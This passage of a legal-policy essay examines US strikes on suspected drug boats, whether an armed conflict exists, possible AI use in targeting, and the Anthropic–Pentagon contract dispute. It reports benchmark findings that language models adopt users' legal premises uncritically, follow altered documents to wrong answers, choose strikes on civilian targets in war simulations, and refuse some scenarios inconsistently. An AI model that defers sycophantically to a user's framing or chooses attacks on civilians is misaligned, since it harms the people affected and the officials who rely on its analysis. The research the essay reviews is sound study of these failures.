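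But Colombia opposes the strikes and prefers to intercept the boats without killing anyone, according to the Lead Inspector General. That makes it difficult to describe the strikes as support for its government. The argument fits Ecuador better. In early 2026, American and Ecuadorian forces jointly struck a training camp of the Comandos de la Frontera, a trafficking group made up of former Colombian guerrillas. However, that was a land operation outside Southern Spear, and even a sound argument about one group would not cover the rest of the 24 groups on the list.

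Defenders could also argue that the campaign itself has by now created an armed conflict. The ICRC counts one-sided attacks towards intensity if the other side is organized, and 248 deaths is more than the highest estimate for the clashes in Macedonia. But the ICRC would add violence together across groups only if they coordinated closely, and some of the cartels, such as Jalisco and Sinaloa, have fought each other. The deaths therefore have to be divided among the groups. If the government had spread 74 strikes evenly over 24 groups, each would have suffered about three strikes and ten deaths.

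This argument also does not cover the early victims, because a state cannot justify its first strike by citing the 73 it carried out later.

Even if a conflict existed, the crews would not automatically be lawful targets. The Pentagon's manual gives delivering ammunition to the front line as an example of direct participation in hostilities. Experts convened by the ICRC agreed that a civilian who drives ammunition from a factory to a port is too far removed from the fighting to be participating directly, and someone who takes cocaine to a buyer is even further removed. When the United States bombed Islamic State's oil trade, the Pentagon concluded that the truck drivers were civilians, although it regarded the oil as a military target.

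The Justice Department has since taken a broader view. In a separate opinion on Venezuela, which the government released, it wrote in connection with the boat strikes that civilians can participate directly in hostilities by "assisting in war-sustaining activities". Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* rejects this reading. If earning money for an armed group were direct participation, a farmer who sold coca to one might lose protection from attack.

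### Drug trafficking as an armed attack

The administration also says it is acting in self-defence. In the notice to Congress, it said the flow of drugs causes "the deaths of tens of thousands of American citizens each year". The best legal support for its position is the rule that whether an act counts as an armed attack depends on the act's scale and effects. Few armed attacks since 1945 have killed as many people as drugs kill in the United States in a year.

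But the rule measures the scale and effects of *force*, and selling cocaine is not force. The International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case that even supplying rebels with weapons, which are made for killing, was not an armed attack. It would be strange if selling a drug to willing buyers were one. Any death is also several steps removed from the boat, because dealers have to distribute the drug and someone has to choose to take it. The administration can reach a toll of tens of thousands only by treating a whole illegal market as one attack, and the Court has not yet accepted that a state may combine even a series of armed raids in this way.

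The claim also has difficulty meeting the necessity requirement. The Coast Guard was stopping boats and detaining crews throughout the campaign, so an alternative to force existed. The government could reply that decades of seizures have not ended the drug trade, but it has not shown that the strikes work better. Southern Command's commander, General Francis Donovan, told the Senate in March 2026 that he could not point to a percentage drop in deaths or in drugs reaching the country. Task & Purpose reported that the command also declined to release its measures of effectiveness. Experts told the watchdogs that traffickers have moved to land routes and container ships.

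Drug boats from South America mostly carry cocaine, whereas most American overdose deaths in recent years have involved fentanyl, which smugglers bring in mainly over land from Mexico. A government that cited all overdose deaths to justify sinking cocaine boats would be counting deaths that the strikes could not prevent.

Because the boats are in international waters, the government does not need to argue that a host state was unwilling or unable to act. Many of the boats probably have no nationality, so the strikes may not involve another state's rights. The law of the sea lets a warship board a boat without nationality, but not destroy it with the crew aboard.

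### Tren de Aragua and Venezuela

When Trump announced the first strike, he said that Tren de Aragua operated under the control of Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. If that had been true, and if the gang had carried out an armed attack, the United States would have had a claim of self-defence against Venezuela itself.

The government's own intelligence agencies mostly disagreed. In a declassified assessment from April 2025, the National Intelligence Council judged that Maduro's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. FBI analysts thought that some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate. These facts do not meet the effective control test, because nobody had shown that Venezuela directed particular operations. They probably do not meet the looser overall control test either, because officials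 who tolerate a gang or take its bribes are not helping to plan its activities.

The administration might have had a stronger argument if it had relied on the conduct of Venezuela's own officers, some of whom it accuses of trafficking. Officers are state organs, so the control tests would not apply. But a prosecutor would have to show that the officers used their official powers, and the trafficking would still not be an armed attack.

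Of the 19 boats struck between April and June 2026, 16 were in the eastern Pacific, where Venezuela has no coast. Maduro's links to Tren de Aragua, whatever they were, could therefore hardly explain most of those strikes.

In January 2026 American forces attacked Venezuela and captured Maduro and his wife. The organization and intensity tests did not apply because the United States was using force against another state on that state's territory. The government released a separate legal opinion on the operation almost at once. Just Security notes that the opinion relies heavily on the president's determinations about facts and law.

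That conflict does not supply what the case for the boat strikes lacks. It began four months after the first strike, and it did not turn traffickers into Venezuelan soldiers. By June the American and Venezuelan governments were working together. An American airstrike coordinated with Venezuelan forces killed Héctor Guerrero Flores, the leader of Tren de Aragua. A database that had recorded the gang in 2025 as an arm of the Venezuelan state would by then have linked it to a government that had helped kill its leader.

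### How a boat becomes a target

Public statements reveal the main steps from the list to a strike, though not the evidence in any single case.

1. Designation. Officials put a group on the list of "designated terrorist organizations", or DTOs. Only these groups are subject to strikes under Southern Spear.
2. Affiliation. Analysts connect the boat or its crew to a listed group. Donovan told Congress that target selection depends both on what people are doing and on whether those on board are members of such a group.
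3. Route and behaviour. The boat is a fast one on what Southern Command calls "established narco-trafficking routes". Since August 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency has shifted its work in the region towards these routes and the networks that use them.
4. Confirmation. The command states that "confirmed intelligence" revealed the boat's involvement in trafficking.
5. Decision. People review the target and order the strike. Early announcements gave Hegseth as the person directing the strikes, and since February 2026 they have given the regional commander.

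The second step is more permissive than Donovan's answer suggests. *Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI*, an investigation by theiceman for the newsletter The After-Action Report, quotes Southern Command's statement to the inspector general that it may target a group's "members, affiliates, and vessels". An affiliate could be a fisherman the group paid for one trip. Hegseth's order reportedly did not require forces to positively identify anyone before attacking, yet a spokesperson for the command told the newsletter that everyone killed was an "affiliated member" of a listed group.

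Both statements could be true only if the military can establish that people are members without knowing who they are. It seems to infer membership from the boat, taking the route and speed as signs of trafficking, taking trafficking as a sign of a link to a group, and treating everyone on board as a member. In Wolf's terms, these are all proxies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the military is right about drugs being on board for 95 percent of the boats it strikes, that 80 percent of those drug boats work for a listed group, and that 70 percent of the people on that group of boats are members rather than hired hands or passengers. If the boats carry similar numbers of people, only about 53 percent of the people killed would be members.

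Some of the people on the boats may have been passengers. Turse (2026), in *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims*, reports that a senior Pentagon official admitted one strike may have killed victims of human trafficking. "Confirmed" is also weaker than it sounds, because the command publishes short videos of the strikes but not the evidence that persuaded it. Even perfect intelligence about the cargo would not show that the people on board were fighters.

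The Pentagon's count of civilian deaths has the same problem. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025 but counted nobody killed on the boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). If the military treats everyone on a boat as a member of a listed group, it will never record a civilian death there, even if its intelligence is poor.

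Air Force Times (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon's inspector general is examining whether forces followed the military's six-phase targeting procedure. The review could find careless intelligence work or missing approvals. But the procedure is designed for choosing and attacking enemy targets, so forces could follow every phase correctly without anyone having shown that there was an enemy in the legal sense.

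### What the designation replaces

In this process, designation replaces the organization and intensity tests. It determines which groups American forces may attack, and the public account describes no later step for assessing how a group is organized or whether it has fought the United States.

Public designation uses different criteria from the laws of war. Under the immigration statute, the secretary of state may list a foreign organization if it engages in terrorist activity, or has the capability and intent to do so, and if it threatens Americans or national security. The secretary does not have to find that the group has a command structure capable of enforcing the laws of war, or that it has fought American forces. These criteria suit the law's ordinary purposes, such as freezing a group's money and prosecuting people who support it. The criteria for the secret military list are unknown.

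A government can even designate something that is not a group. In November 2025 the State Department listed the Cartel de los Soles, a name for alleged trafficking by Venezuelan officers, as a foreign terrorist organization. When the Justice Department revised its indictment of Maduro in January 2026, it stopped describing the supposed cartel as an organization and described it as a system of patronage instead. A program that checked the terrorist list would have returned "yes" for the cartel, even though there was no group to which a lawyer could apply the organization test.

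For software, though, a designation is very convenient. Someone enters a name, the answer is yes or no, and the program can check it instantly. The rule for a strike would need only four such fields:

- the group is on the list
- the boat or crew is affiliated with the group
- the boat is carrying drugs
- the boat is in international waters.

A gang of smugglers could meet all four conditions even if it has never fired at an American and falls apart whenever its leader is arrested. The table of indicators above has ten rows, several with conflicting evidence and none with an agreed weight, so an engineer programming a legal check would find the list far easier to use. No public evidence shows that Southern Command has such a program, and people could apply the conditions with a paper form.

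The label "DTO" can mislead because it has two meanings. The military uses it for "designated terrorist organization", but American drug agencies have long used it for "drug trafficking organization". The Lead Inspector General distinguishes the two, since only the first makes a group subject to strikes under Southern Spear. If someone merged two databases whose "DTO" columns used different meanings, every ordinary trafficking gang listed could acquire a status that allows the military to kill its members.

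The boat strikes also expose a weakness in tools that record a human decision. The president determined that a conflict existed, the Justice Department wrote an opinion, and the administration notified Congress. A target record could include all three, with names and dates, and pass any check that someone had considered whether a conflict existed. But if most experts are right, the determination was wrong. To catch that error, a reviewer would need not only the president's determination but also evidence of which attacks each group had carried out, against whom, and under whose command.

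The dates would at least raise questions, because when the first boat was struck, the record could have shown a designation and an order to strike, but not the written opinion, which did not exist until three days later.

### The evidence about AI

Nobody has established that AI helped choose the boats, but Southern Command has had the Maven Smart System for years. A Palantir product sheet lists the command as a user, and a contractor has advertised a job there integrating Maven into the displays commanders use to follow operations. The command asked for another $3 million for Maven in 2027.

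Cameron Stanley, Southern Command's former science and technology adviser and now the Pentagon's AI chief, told Manson that the command had previously used Maven to identify a drug boat, which officers then boarded. Another official told Manson that Maven had helped detect, classify and intercept more than three dozen suspicious vessels, but this figure is not specific to Southern Command. Neither account concerns the boats the command has destroyed since September 2025.

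At a Senate hearing on 19 March 2026, Donovan came closest to discussing AI in the strikes. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked him to promise not to use AI in a decision to use lethal force. Donovan described the previous night's targeting process and said, "There were only humans involved. The data was helping us make decisions." His statement rules out a machine that decides on its own but leaves open how the data was produced. An officer who approved a target that Maven had found could describe the process in the same words.

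A spokesperson for the command told The After-Action Report that its tools and procedures were "non-disclosable". A source familiar with the operations said that Special Operations Command was adamant it had not used Maven in the strikes. This denial is direct evidence that special operations forces did not use Maven, but it comes second-hand from an anonymous source and may not cover every unit in the campaign.

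The evidence that the military used Maven is circumstantial. Jesselyn Radack, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, told the newsletter that finding small, fast boats in a huge area is the kind of problem Maven was built for, and that the pace of the strikes suggests AI. The first point is somewhat persuasive, but the second is weak, because 74 strikes in 15 months is about one every six days, and the Coast Guard intercepted more shipments between April and June 2026 than the military destroyed boats. However, the number of strikes does not show how many boats analysts had to examine to find each target, and software would save the most time on that work.

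If Maven did help, it probably did the same task as in the case Stanley described, when it found a boat for officers to board. Only the orders given to the people who received the alert would have differed.

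## Language models and the dispute over "any lawful use"

A programmer had to turn each legal indicator into a number to score the Ridge Front and the Harbour Network. Roscini's doubt that anyone can turn open-ended legal standards into code applies mainly to this step. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, don't require that conversion. A lawyer can give a model the Boškoski judgment and a file of incident reports, ask in plain English whether a group is organized enough to be a party to an armed conflict, and get an answer with reasons.

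Language models still have the problem of weights. If a model called the badly disciplined Ridge Front organized, it would have given discipline little weight, although nobody chose that weighting, and it might give a different answer the next time. The model can write a justification, but this may not describe how it reached its answer, whereas anyone can check the arithmetic of a weighted average.

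It would be safer to use a model to sort the evidence than to reach the verdict. It could read thousands of reports and sort the evidence under each of the courts' indicators, with a source and date for every item. Some indicators would have no evidence, and the lawyers could ask the intelligence staff about those. People would still have to check the entries, because models can attribute violence to an armed group without evidence. Muki and Owolabi warn that such errors can make a state's coercive response look objective.

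A model could also draft the best arguments for and against finding that an armed conflict exists, which is awkward for a government lawyer to do when superiors have already announced a conclusion.

A language model would be most useful for flagging a missing premise. If an officer asks for a list of group X's members to attack, the model could respond that membership makes people targets only if there is an armed conflict with the group, and that the file contains a terrorist designation but no assessment of the group's organization or of the fighting. Maven already runs language models, but public descriptions of it include no such check.

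### Taking the user's word for it

Models often fail to question what a user tells them about the law. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models in the role of a lawyer interviewing a simulated client. The 461 cases came from Chinese and American court records, and each client held the beliefs of one party, which the court had often rejected. The model could ask questions for up to ten turns before writing a legal memo. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored only 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning.

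In one case about performance pay, the client believed that an employer had underpaid wages. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95 percent of the relevant facts and made no unsupported claims, but it adopted the client's theory without checking whether the bonus had any basis in a contract or policy, and it scored zero on the legal issues. Similarly, if an officer tells a model that the country is at war with group X, the model could report every clash accurately without checking whether there is a war.

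Clients who said little caused more problems than clients who argued. When one client gave short, evasive answers, the model Kimi K2.6 filled the gaps with assumptions that strengthened the client's case. A government that withholds its evidence about a group's discipline could lead a model to make the same mistake. The disputes were ordinary domestic ones, so the results are only indirect evidence of how models would handle the laws of war.

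Official documents can mislead models even more. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws affect one another, such as whether one repeals another. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5 percent correctly from memory and 97.5 percent with the relevant documents. With subtly altered documents, it scored 14 percent, well below the 25 percent or so expected from guessing among the four options. The altered texts were therefore steering it towards wrong answers, even though its instructions allowed it to disregard misleading material.

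This result is only limited evidence against the models, because a human lawyer would probably also trust a forged regulation on an obscure subject. But the documents given to a military model might include a genuine memorandum that wrongly concludes that an armed conflict exists. The model would have to treat the memorandum as one party's opinion and check it against the evidence. A larger model would not necessarily do this better. In the same experiment, an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters scored 13.4 percent on the altered documents, while a Llama model with 8 billion scored 31.8 percent.

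The form of a question also affects how well a model answers it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.1 percent on multiple-choice exam questions about international law. When Molfetta and colleagues deleted the questions and showed it only the answer options, it still scored 84.3 percent. When they replaced the correct option with a statement that none of the options was correct, it scored 58.4 percent. The model evidently relied in part on what a correct answer usually looks like. An officer's question comes without options, so a high exam score is weak evidence that the model would answer it well.

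Rewording the question could therefore be a problem too. Two lawyers on the same staff might get different answers about the same facts if one asked whether there was an armed conflict and the other asked whether law-enforcement rules applied.

### The "Red Lines and Grey Zones" benchmark

Researchers have begun to test models on the laws of war directly. The October 2025 benchmark *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, in 90 simulated crises. In each, a single model played six invented countries for 14 turns. Each crisis began when Oceana launched a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland with missiles, aircraft and landing forces. The scenario text was always the same, but the setting was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, to test whether the region made a difference.

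On each turn, every country could choose up to three of 30 actions, ranging from peace talks to airstrikes. Five of the actions were strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as ports and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. The benchmark counted the dual-use and civilian strikes. It also assigned each type of target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three deadly attacks in UCDP's event data.

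| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | About 2 in 3 | About 1 in 3 | About 1 in 6 |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected civilian deaths per dual-use or civilian strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

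All three models attacked civilian targets in some simulations, and all chose more harmful strikes later in the crisis. The region made little difference. The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between Llama and Gemini.

Half of the options on the menu were strikes, which the paper acknowledges may have encouraged the models to attack. Developers have also released much more capable models since then. The results are still good evidence that a model can choose an attack whose description mentions heavy civilian casualties.

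The paper states that it tests the rules on conduct during a conflict and leaves out the rules on resorting to force. The scenario is a war between states, so the organization and intensity tests don't apply, but it raises questions about self-defence. Oceana calls its attack pre-emptive, and a distant power, Paxon, has to decide whether to fight on Eastland's side. Under the Nicaragua judgment, Paxon would need a request for help from Eastland. The benchmark records what Paxon bombs but does not score whether Paxon had a right to use force.

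### Other tests of models on the laws of war

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Three experts in military law wrote checklists for judging the models' plans. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law 92 percent of the time, while Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, complied 31 percent of the time. Li and colleagues found that most violations happened because a model failed to identify that a legal limit applied. Missing the question of whether there is a conflict would be the same kind of failure.

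However, their benchmark could not reveal that failure. It includes 105 civil wars and insurgencies, and in many of them it must once have been unclear whether the threshold had been met. But the researchers started from databases of known conflicts, so they had assumed it was met before testing any model.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military rules. The models tested averaged between 81 and 95 percent. Each question has a single source, which determines the correct answer, and the researchers removed questions on which their reviewers disagreed. This makes the scoring reliable, but it cannot detect a model that presents a disputed view as settled. For example, the Pentagon and the ICRC disagree about whether an armed group's cook is a lawful target, so a benchmark built this way would have to mark one of their positions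 wrong or drop the question.

Models may know less about the rules that apply outside armed conflict. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on realistic human rights scenarios, and overall scores ranged from 0.339 to 0.577. The tasks differ too much from the military quiz to compare the scores directly. But if the difference is real, a model would be better at applying the rules of war than those that apply when there is no war.

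*Red Lines and Grey Zones* credits Mavi and colleagues (2025) with another approach, which is to give models unlawful targeting orders and see whether they refuse. But refusals are a poor guide to legal understanding. In WARBENCH, Claude Opus 4.6 refused fewer scenarios than GPT-5.4 Pro (8.1 percent against 18.4 percent), yet complied with the law more often. The commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet region, although the violence was similar.

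None of these benchmarks asks a model whether an armed conflict exists.

### How to test the threshold

A suitable test would need perhaps 50 situations, including clear cases of conflict, clear cases of ordinary crime and several borderline ones. Real cases would need invented names, because models were probably trained on text about the Haradinaj judgment and could repeat its finding that the conflict began on 22 April 1998. Each file would stop at a set date, so that the model had only the information available to a lawyer at the time. The researchers would then vary the prompt.

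| Change to the prompt | What a good model would do |
|---|---|
| None: it asks whether there is an armed conflict | Apply both tests and say what evidence is missing |
| It says there is a conflict and asks for targets | Point out that the file does not establish a conflict |
| It adds that the government has designated the group | Give the same answer as before |
| It adds an official memorandum asserting a conflict | Check the memorandum against the facts |
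| It swaps the names of the two sides' countries | Give the same answer as before |
| It rewords the question or reorders the indicators | Give the same answer as before |
| It removes the daily clashes from the file | Reconsider its finding on intensity |

The last change is necessary because otherwise a model that always gave the same answer would get credit for consistency. *Poli-Bias* (2026) already uses the name swap. It gives a model the same scenario about child soldiers twice, once with Armenia as the aggressor and once with Azerbaijan, and compares the legal classifications.

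Researchers could measure consistency without knowing the correct answers. Suppose a model finds an armed conflict in 20 of the 50 situations when the prompt is neutral, and in 34 when it includes the memorandum. If repeating each prompt rules out chance, the memorandum changes the model's answers in at least 14 situations. For borderline situations, lawyers with different views would write reference answers, and a good response would explain where the lawyers disagree. The raid by group X could test answers about self-defence in the same way, since a model that gave only one of the four legal views would leave out the dispute.

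The test should also count false alarms. If a model questioned whether Israel and Hamas were in an armed conflict after 7 October 2023, officers would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over who may limit the use of language models. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to the later court opinion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or for "mass surveillance of Americans".

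The conflict escalated quickly in early 2026:

- January: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directs the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.
- 24 February: Hegseth meets Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gives the company until 27 February to accept such a term.
- 26 February: Anthropic refuses.
- 3 March: Hegseth formally determines that the use of Claude in the department's systems is a significant "supply chain risk".
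- 6 March: the Pentagon's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon.

Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic held to its two limits, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon also worried that the company might interfere with the product. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the appeals court's majority as saying the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions.

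Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. In August, a federal judge in California found one designation unlawful. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. According to Huamani, the judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI.

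On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. Both rulings can stand because they concern different legal powers, but the judges disagreed about how dangerous Anthropic's products were.

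On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the majority's reading gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth did not give the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). As of 20 November, the court had not ruled on the request. Morse expected the court to grant it because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

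Hegseth's directive covers the Pentagon's AI contracts in general, so its wording also matters to other suppliers. OpenAI, Google and xAI won Pentagon contracts in the same summer as Anthropic, for AI agents that could help with planning and other military work. A supplier that accepted "any lawful use" without further conditions would have contractual grounds to object only to unlawful uses.

### Who decides what is lawful

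The phrase "any lawful use" sets a standard but does not specify who applies it. This omission matters less where courts regularly decide the legal question. If the Pentagon used a model to read Americans' private messages, for example, judges could draw on many earlier cases about searches. But no court rules in advance on whether an armed conflict exists, so when that is disputed, the clause lets the Pentagon act on the government's own classification.

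If the Pentagon used a company's model to find targets for the boat strikes, it could cite the secret Justice Department opinion and say that the use was lawful. To object, the company would have to dispute an opinion it had not been allowed to read.

The appeals court's wording suggests the same conclusion. The majority referred to functions that the department "deems contractually authorized and necessary". If a contract authorizes every lawful use, the department can decide what the contract authorizes by deciding what is lawful. But the judges were interpreting a procurement statute, so the phrase is only weak evidence of how a court would read such a contract.

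Anthropic's two prohibitions would not have solved this problem either. If officers used Claude to pick out a suspected drug boat and then ordered the strike themselves, this would probably not count as autonomous warfare, because people would have made the decision. Tracking one foreign boat is also not mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon could therefore have accepted both conditions and still used Claude in a campaign that most experts consider unlawful.

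There are good reasons not to leave the decision to a company. The state is responsible under international law for what its forces do. It also has the intelligence about the group, and its leaders answer to Congress and voters. A company has its own commercial interests, and it could endanger soldiers and civilians if it disabled its software during an operation over a disagreement with the government's lawyers. But the government is not a neutral judge of whether it may kill people as enemies, and a supplier is one of the few outsiders that can ask for its reasons. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

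An officer could also supply the government's classification in the prompt by telling the model that there is an armed conflict. A model that behaved like those in DLawBench would build its analysis on that statement. A company could train its model to question the premise, but the Pentagon might see this as the kind of interference it feared from Anthropic. The Pentagon would have a stronger complaint if the model refused the task than if it pointed out the missing finding and then completed the task.

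## Proposals for building legal conditions into targeting software

The Pentagon might treat a supplier's unrequested legal check as interference, but a government could ask for one. Lawyers, researchers and campaigners have proposed several ways to build legal limits into military AI. Most of these proposals concern how to choose targets lawfully during a war, so they would need adapting to address whether a war exists.

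### Coding the law in three steps

Tax software such as TurboTax can reliably work out what someone owes, but concepts such as proportionality are much harder to code because they are abstract and depend on context. Deeks draws this contrast in the Lieber Institute's *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022), which summarizes a book chapter of the same name. Lawyers often describe it as the difference between rules and standards. UCDP's threshold of 25 deaths is a rule that anyone can apply once they know the death count, while the organization and intensity tests are standards that require judgment.

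In the chapter itself, Deeks (2020) proposes a process in which people apply the law both before and after the software runs:

1. Lawyers and programmers identify the applicable law and the facts that matter most to it.
2. Programmers build those facts into the software and train it on past cases. They can also set it to show only predictions in which it has high confidence.
3. The software makes a prediction, and military lawyers decide whether the person or object meets the legal test.

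The Lieber Institute's *Will Autonomy in U.S. Military Operations Centralize Legal Decision-making?* (2020), also by Deeks, applies this process to detention. In a war between states, an army may intern civilians only if they are a serious threat to security. The lawyers would start from the relevant articles of the Fourth Geneva Convention and choose facts such as a person's past hostile acts, age and contacts with armed groups. The software would estimate how dangerous each person was, and a lawyer would advise the commander whether to hold them.

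Lawyers decide whether an armed conflict exists in the first step, when they determine which law applies. In the detention example, they have already decided that there is a war between states, and the later steps do not revisit the question. If the war ended, the software would keep estimating how dangerous people were. Unless someone stored the lawyers' answer with the program, it would run as if a conflict existed.

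A government could also try to apply the three steps to the threshold itself. The courts' indicators would be the relevant facts, and lawyers would still make the final decision. But the second step must be trained on past cases, and findings of no armed conflict are rare. Without that step, the software would only collect evidence for the lawyers.

Deeks expects a side benefit, because coding could force officials, perhaps from several departments, to settle more questions in advance and agree more clearly on the applicable law. An engineer who asks which rules govern attacks on a group's members needs a definite answer. The military may resist, partly because it might not want to put numbers on decisions it now makes under flexible standards.

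However, officials can agree and still be wrong. Most experts think the lawyers who approved the boat strikes were wrong, and that group was reportedly small. Involving more officials could have helped, and Deeks suggests that coding legal conditions into software might do that.

### Telling companies what the law requires

Private companies write much of the software, and they may not know what the law requires of it. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, find that Britain's Ministry of Defence has given these companies little help. Its main directive on responsible AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law, and it tells companies to get their own legal advice. Most British AI companies are small, and many have no lawyers on staff. Even a large company could not settle what the law requires, because the state must decide what its own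 obligations are.

Sari and Evans want the ministry to work out what the law requires of each kind of system, turn this into performance requirements and give these to companies early. Otherwise a legal review may find that an expensive, finished product can't be used lawfully. The more money the government has spent by then, the stronger the pressure to bend the law to fit the product.

A fictional system that recommends a strike based on flawed data about civilians illustrates the difficulty of building legal conditions into targeting software. If the system had to verify targets itself, its developers would need to know how certain it must be. There is no agreement on whether "high" certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98.

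Sari and Evans also distinguish factual determinations from legal ones. Software makes a factual determination when it labels an object as a certain type of vehicle, and a legal one when it labels the object a military objective. The same distinction applies to the threshold for armed conflict. Software could establish, for example, that there were 40 clashes in January, while the government could reserve for people the legal conclusion that the clashes amount to an armed conflict.

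Sari and Evans assume an armed conflict between states in their example. That is reasonable in an analysis of precautions, but a ministry that followed their method could write detailed requirements about civilian harm and never mention the threshold. The ministry could easily add a requirement that the system not propose anyone as a target because of membership in a group unless a current legal finding covers that group. A company could build and test it without knowing anything about the organization test.

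### Orders that software can check

The proposal closest to such a feature is the "Autonomy Under Law Architecture" in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). It is a general scheme for controlling AI agents in business and government, with a part on defence. A register would link each system to a legally responsible person or body. Orders to the system would be signed digital documents containing conditions that software can check. Before the system acted, a separate component called a "legal interlock" would compare the proposed action with those documents, then allow it, refuse it or send it to a named officer.

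In the military version, the rules of engagement and the mission plan become documents of this kind. They set the area, period and classes of target, and the system's authority lapses outside those limits even if it has lost contact with headquarters. Commanders can delegate only narrower authority than their own. A log records who approved each action and which version of the orders applied.

If a mission plan authorizes strikes on "armed members of group X" in one province until 30 June, the interlock would stop a strike on 1 July or one across the provincial border. But it would allow a strike in the province on 29 June even if group X had never been organized enough to be a party to a conflict, because it compares the strike with the plan and does not check whether the plan is lawful.

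The scheme partly addresses this by allowing an order to include a clause that applies the legislation and court decisions in force at the time of each action. However, there is usually no statute or judgment on whether a conflict with a particular group exists at that moment. Someone would have to write and sign that finding and make the mission plan depend on it. This would be a modest extension, since the architecture has room for such a document.

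Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that badly drafted orders could do more harm than having none. If an officer approves an action without evaluating it, the system records the approval but does not block the action. Commanders and legal officers would still have to judge whether an attack was lawful. The team is running simulations to compare the harm done by AI agents with and without the architecture, but has not published results, so there is no evidence yet that it works.

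### Calls for research, a halt and answers

Blanchard and Bruun are more cautious. They recommend that states consider whether decision-support systems need their own international talks, draw on lessons from the debate about autonomous weapons, and commission research on the gaps. They say human rights law deserves more attention. Research on it would be directly relevant to killings outside armed conflict.

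*AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the campaign group Article 36, goes much further and calls on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist. It also calls for governments to disclose which targeting functions they use and what harm results, and to give people a right to keep their personal data out of these systems. Article 36 argues that the technology has so far led to more attacks with little human evaluation, and that this should outweigh hypothetical benefits to civilians.

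A halt would prevent software from generating thousands of targets from an unexamined assumption about war, but it would not make governments examine that assumption. Southern Command could use a list of designated groups to choose which drug boats to target without any AI. The call also covers only targeting "in armed conflict", so it would not apply to a government that used AI to choose people to kill outside one, although the group behind the call would presumably object even more strongly to that.

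The US Congress has become more interested in the subject. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* discusses new legislative proposals in a year when military AI drew wide attention, partly because of a report that the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Maduro. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) discuss what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and civilian protection. A separate list, Just Security's *U.S. Boat Strike Campaign*, challenges the claim that an armed conflict exists.

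A lawmaker could connect the legal threshold to the targeting software by asking where a target record shows that lawyers have found an armed conflict with the group, who entered that finding, and when it expires. An official could answer most of this without revealing any intelligence.

### What existing rules require

The campaign group takes its name from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states. The article requires the treaty's parties to review whether using any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law. The United States is not a party, but its military also reviews weapons.

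Sari and Evans think these reviews will miss many decision-support tools, because a program that gives a commander a recommendation is not a weapon or, in their view, a means or method of warfare. The program would probably count as a method of warfare if other systems struck its targets with no further decision.

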